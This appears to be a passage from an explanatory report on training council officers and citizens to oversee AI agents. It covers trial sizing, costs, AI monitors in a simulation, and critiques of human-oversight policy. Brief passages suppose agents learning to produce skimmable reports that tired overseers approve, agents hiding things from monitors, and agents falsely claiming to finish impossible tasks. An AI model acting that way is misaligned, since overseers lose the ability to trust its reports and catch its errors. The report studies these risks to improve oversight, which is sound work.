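(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares this difference, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

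The 170 judgements have to be *independent*, meaning that knowing one pupil's result doesn't help you predict another's. Classmates' results aren't independent, because the whole class may have had an excellent teacher or a noisy room. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity as the share of all variation in results that lies between classes. At 0, classmates are no more alike than pupils from different classes, and at 1, everyone in a class gets the same result.

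With one judgement per pupil, classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the evaluator multiplies the 170 by a *design effect* of 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The answer is 578 pupils per group. That is just over 23 classes, so the trial needs 24 in each group, or 48 in all. The true correlation could easily be higher or lower, which would change the answer a great deal:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Pupils per group | Classes per group |
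|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 170 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 374 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 578 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 986 | 40 |

If two judgements by the same pupil have a correlation of 0.3, giving each pupil ten planted errors to find would reduce the number of classes needed only from 24 to about 19. It is still worth doing, because the evaluator can learn very little about a pupil from one judgement. The evaluator should also recruit a few spare classes, since some will drop out before the six-month test.

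One council has too few officers to run such a trial. With 40 planted errors per officer and the same correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 54 officers in each group. Nine councils with 12 officers each could run it together, assigning officers to groups at random within each council.

Harm is even harder to measure because it is rarer. To detect a fall in wrong decisions from 2 to 1 percent of closed cases, reviewers would have to recheck about 2,300 cases per group, and more after allowing for similarity between cases. Planted errors are therefore the practical choice for the main measure. The sample of closed cases is still useful for checking whether real errors are moving in the same direction.

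These figures concern only caught errors. The evaluator should also plan how to measure false alarms and set a limit on how far they may rise before the course counts as a failure.

### Separating the technical, civic and environmental parts

If the 20-hour citizens' course works, a school will want to know which parts made the difference. A *factorial trial* can test the technical, civic and environmental parts at once by giving each possible combination of them to a different group of classes. The technical part is the 11 hours on checking outputs and on how AI works, the civic part is the seven hours on intervening, law and procedure, and the environmental part takes two hours. Three parts make eight combinations, so 48 classes would allow six for each. Classes that miss a part should spend the same time on ordinary lessons, so that the groups don't differ in how much attention they get.

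Here are some invented results:

| Parts taught | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Environmental | 41% |
| Civic | 42% |
| Civic and environmental | 41% |
| Technical | 53% |
| Technical and environmental | 54% |
| Technical and civic | 58% |
| All three | 59% |

To find the effect of the technical part, the evaluator compares the average of the four rows that include it (56 percent) with the average of the four that don't (41 percent). The difference is 15 points. The same method gives 3 points for the civic part and 0.5 for the environmental part. Every class counts in all three comparisons, so one trial with 48 classes can replace three separate trials that would need 144 in total.

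An estimate from a trial this size has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 15-point result for the technical part would be convincing, but the environmental result would be compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. A school could say it had found no sign of a benefit for oversight, but not that it had ruled one out.

The civic part seems to add 5 points when pupils also take the technical part and only 1 when they don't. This difference is called an *interaction*, and measuring it as precisely as the effect of a single part takes about four times as many classes. The 4-point gap would therefore be very weak evidence that the two parts work better together.

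The trial should also measure two skills that a test of finding errors would miss. Civic lessons should mainly help pupils send a good request to the right office, and environmental lessons should help them estimate an agent's electricity use.

### What a caught error costs

Suppose the council trains 12 officers for 52 hours each. At £25 an hour, their time costs £15,600. If teaching and practice files cost another £8,400, the total is £24,000. If the officers' hit rate rose from 40 to 55 percent, they would catch 7.5 more of the agent's 50 monthly errors, or 90 more a year, at about £267 each.

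For the same price, the council might buy software that compares the pages received with the pages processed. If 30 of the 50 monthly errors are missing pages, officers already catch 12 of them, and the software would catch the other 18.

| Purchase | Extra errors caught in a year | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|
| Course alone | 90 | £267 |
| Page-count software alone | 216 | £111 |
| Course, once the software is running | 36 | £667 |

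The course looks much worse in the last row because the software has already removed the easy errors. It might still be worthwhile, since £667 is little to spend to spare someone with lung disease a year in the wrong flat. But the council should install the software first. The calculation assumes the gain lasts all year. If it halved after six months, the course alone would cost about £356 per error.

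### Comparing training with other safeguards

Mitchell and colleagues list training as one of six kinds of support for overseers. The others are making people think before they approve, choosing carefully which decisions need a person, monitoring reviewers, managing workload, and designing roles so that nobody gains from approving bad work. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working when an overseer's judgement fades, because they don't depend on it. Training does depend on that judgement. They recommend using several measures together, though nobody has tested the whole set.

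The evidence for better interfaces as an alternative to training is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who supervised an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, with 12 employees of a large technology company, the person and the agent together gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy barely changed, though 12 people are too few to rule out a useful gain. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right. The warning display that helped doctors in Lahore did better, perhaps because it flagged the cases they should doubt.

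More time and authority may be worth more than a course if officers already know what to look for. Doubling the review of each file from four minutes to eight would take an extra 800 hours a year at 1,000 files a month. At £25 an hour, that is £20,000 a year, so the extra time would have to catch 75 more errors a year to match the course's cost of £267 per extra error caught. The nine councils could test both by giving some officers the course, some the extra time, some both and some neither. Authority costs almost nothing, because the head of service only has to write down who may hold a letter.

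AI monitors now perform well in at least one simulation. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), small AI agents did back-office work for an imaginary online shop, such as paying refunds and correcting stock records. Five AI models then supervised the work. Each saw the work so far before every irreversible action and could replace one action per run. The supervisors didn't know that 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure.

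The supervisors stepped in on 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs, and on one to eight of the 25 good ones. Their interventions did not always prevent failure, but they raised the success rate on failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points compared with letting the agent take its own action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding the decisive mistake after a failure but the weakest at preventing one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best supervisor. A council should therefore test how well a monitor prevents failures during live runs, and it may not need to buy the most expensive model.

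Canale and Soulis tested no human supervisors, so their results can't show that AI monitors are better than trained people. Most of their runs were heading for failure, whereas only one housing file in 20 contains an error. False-alarm rates of 4 to 32 percent would produce 38 to 304 false alarms a month on the council's 950 correct files. The agents made honest mistakes, and a monitor might do worse against an agent that was hiding something.

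*Stricter rules* can make a supplier test its system before anyone uses it, so thousands of officers don't each have to find the same fault. But rules take years to introduce and need a competent body to enforce them, as the delays to the EU AI Act show.

Not deploying the agent is the only option that removes its risks completely, but it brings back the errors of the old method, which may be more common than the agent's, as they seemed to be in Newham. A council should have experienced officers recheck two sets of cases, one decided by the old method and one by the agent with trained overseers, and reject the agent if more serious harm remains in its set.

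### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often can't, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Yet an agency can use its human reviewers to justify adopting a flawed system. When the system does harm, the reviewers take the blame rather than the people who built or chose it.

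On this argument, a good training course could make matters worse, because a certified reviewer is a more convincing excuse than an untrained one. The concern is still current. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American policies on government AI.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, test whether the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and test results to public review. After adoption, it should track overrides. This is a good reply to his own objection, and a trial like the one above could supply the evidence. If trained officers still miss 45 percent of planted errors, residents should see that figure before the council signs the contract. A council that publishes only the number of certificates is doing what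 Green fears. Someone outside the council should choose the planted errors, because a council that wants to buy a system has an incentive to pick easy ones.

Mitchell and colleagues raise a different problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can read them. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, and they lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, the next version may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed reports that tired people approve. The effects of a week-long course would have to withstand these pressures every working day.

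The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and some parts are better supported than others. Research on lasting skill loss gives mixed results, and Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential". They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. It does suggest that agents should ask for fewer, more meaningful approvals. For example, the agent could finish a batch of letters and show the officer everything it changed, instead of asking about every step.

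### Does training shift responsibility from companies to citizens?

Employers and software companies may find it convenient to tell people to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI products urge users to "double-check" outputs but give them almost no means of doing so properly. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes a similar complaint about data protection law, under which a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by setting up a human review department without seriously reconsidering the technology. The work then falls to scattered reviewers with little power.

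One reply is that checking something doesn't make a person responsible for it. A customer who notices a mistake in a restaurant bill hasn't taken over the restaurant's duty to add up correctly. The same is true of the housing applicant who asks for her data. Without this knowledge, she would be worse off and the supplier would be no more responsible.

This reply works for citizens defending their own interests, but it is weaker for officers, whose employer may hold them formally responsible for every approval. The supplier's contract can protect officers better than a course can. It could require the supplier to pay for correcting each confirmed error, fund the officers' practice time and repair reported faults by a fixed date. The council should also state that it won't discipline officers for errors they had no reasonable chance to catch.

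There is still a political risk that a government will fund lessons because they are cheaper and less controversial than regulating companies. Voters can watch for this by asking what the government requires of suppliers in the year it launches a course.

### What people can still oversee when AI is better at the work

AI systems may soon be better than officers at applying the housing rules, and better than other people at much harder work. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people's judgement is easiest to replace where a test can show whether an answer is correct. In Canale and Soulis's simulation, a program determined the correct refund to the cent. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI systems working as researchers significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, all of which public benchmarks could measure.

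Models did worse on questions whose answers couldn't be looked up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of model-written proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time.

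The comparison favours people, because the "correct" answers are human preferences. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. According to Baig and colleagues, the ten researchers who scored the proposals had between six months and four years of experience, and at first they agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had discussed the proposals in twos and the analysis kept only judgements they felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent once the benchmark included only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side could form a considered opinion, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

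*IdeaTaste* (2026) adds some support using a different method. Its researchers had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers scientists published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chances of success. The ratings of success are also human forecasts, but the gap is a reason to worry about judging AI proposals by how well they read.

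People may not keep this lead for long. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A course shouldn't promise learners that their judgement will always be better than a machine's.

However, checking answers is only one part of oversight. People also set a system's aims, limit what it may do, and decide who answers for the results. Even if the housing agent became more accurate than any officer, it couldn't learn from an applicant's file whether lung disease should count for more than an overcrowded flat, because that depends on what residents owe each other. Councillors have to decide that and defend the decision at an election. They also have to decide whether the agent may withdraw an offer without a person's approval, and who pays compensation when it gets a case wrong. An AI system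 might give excellent advice on all of this, but skill at predicting or calculating doesn't give it the authority to choose between residents.

These powers are of little use if nobody can tell whether the agent keeps to the aims and limits. People can check some things without being as skilled as the agent. An officer can visit a flat to see whether it has steps. An independent team can recheck a random sample of cases, and analysts can compare results between groups of applicants. The council can also run a monitor from another supplier and test it with planted errors, as it would test an officer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving the agent impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't do them.

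For some systems, none of these checks would work, for example because the harm would appear only after many years or events move too fast for anyone to step in. Gaube and colleagues add that scholars question whether human oversight is ethically defensible at all in some fields, such as lethal autonomous weapons. If people can't check a system in any of these ways, training more of them won't make it safe. The remaining choices are to give it less power or not to use it.
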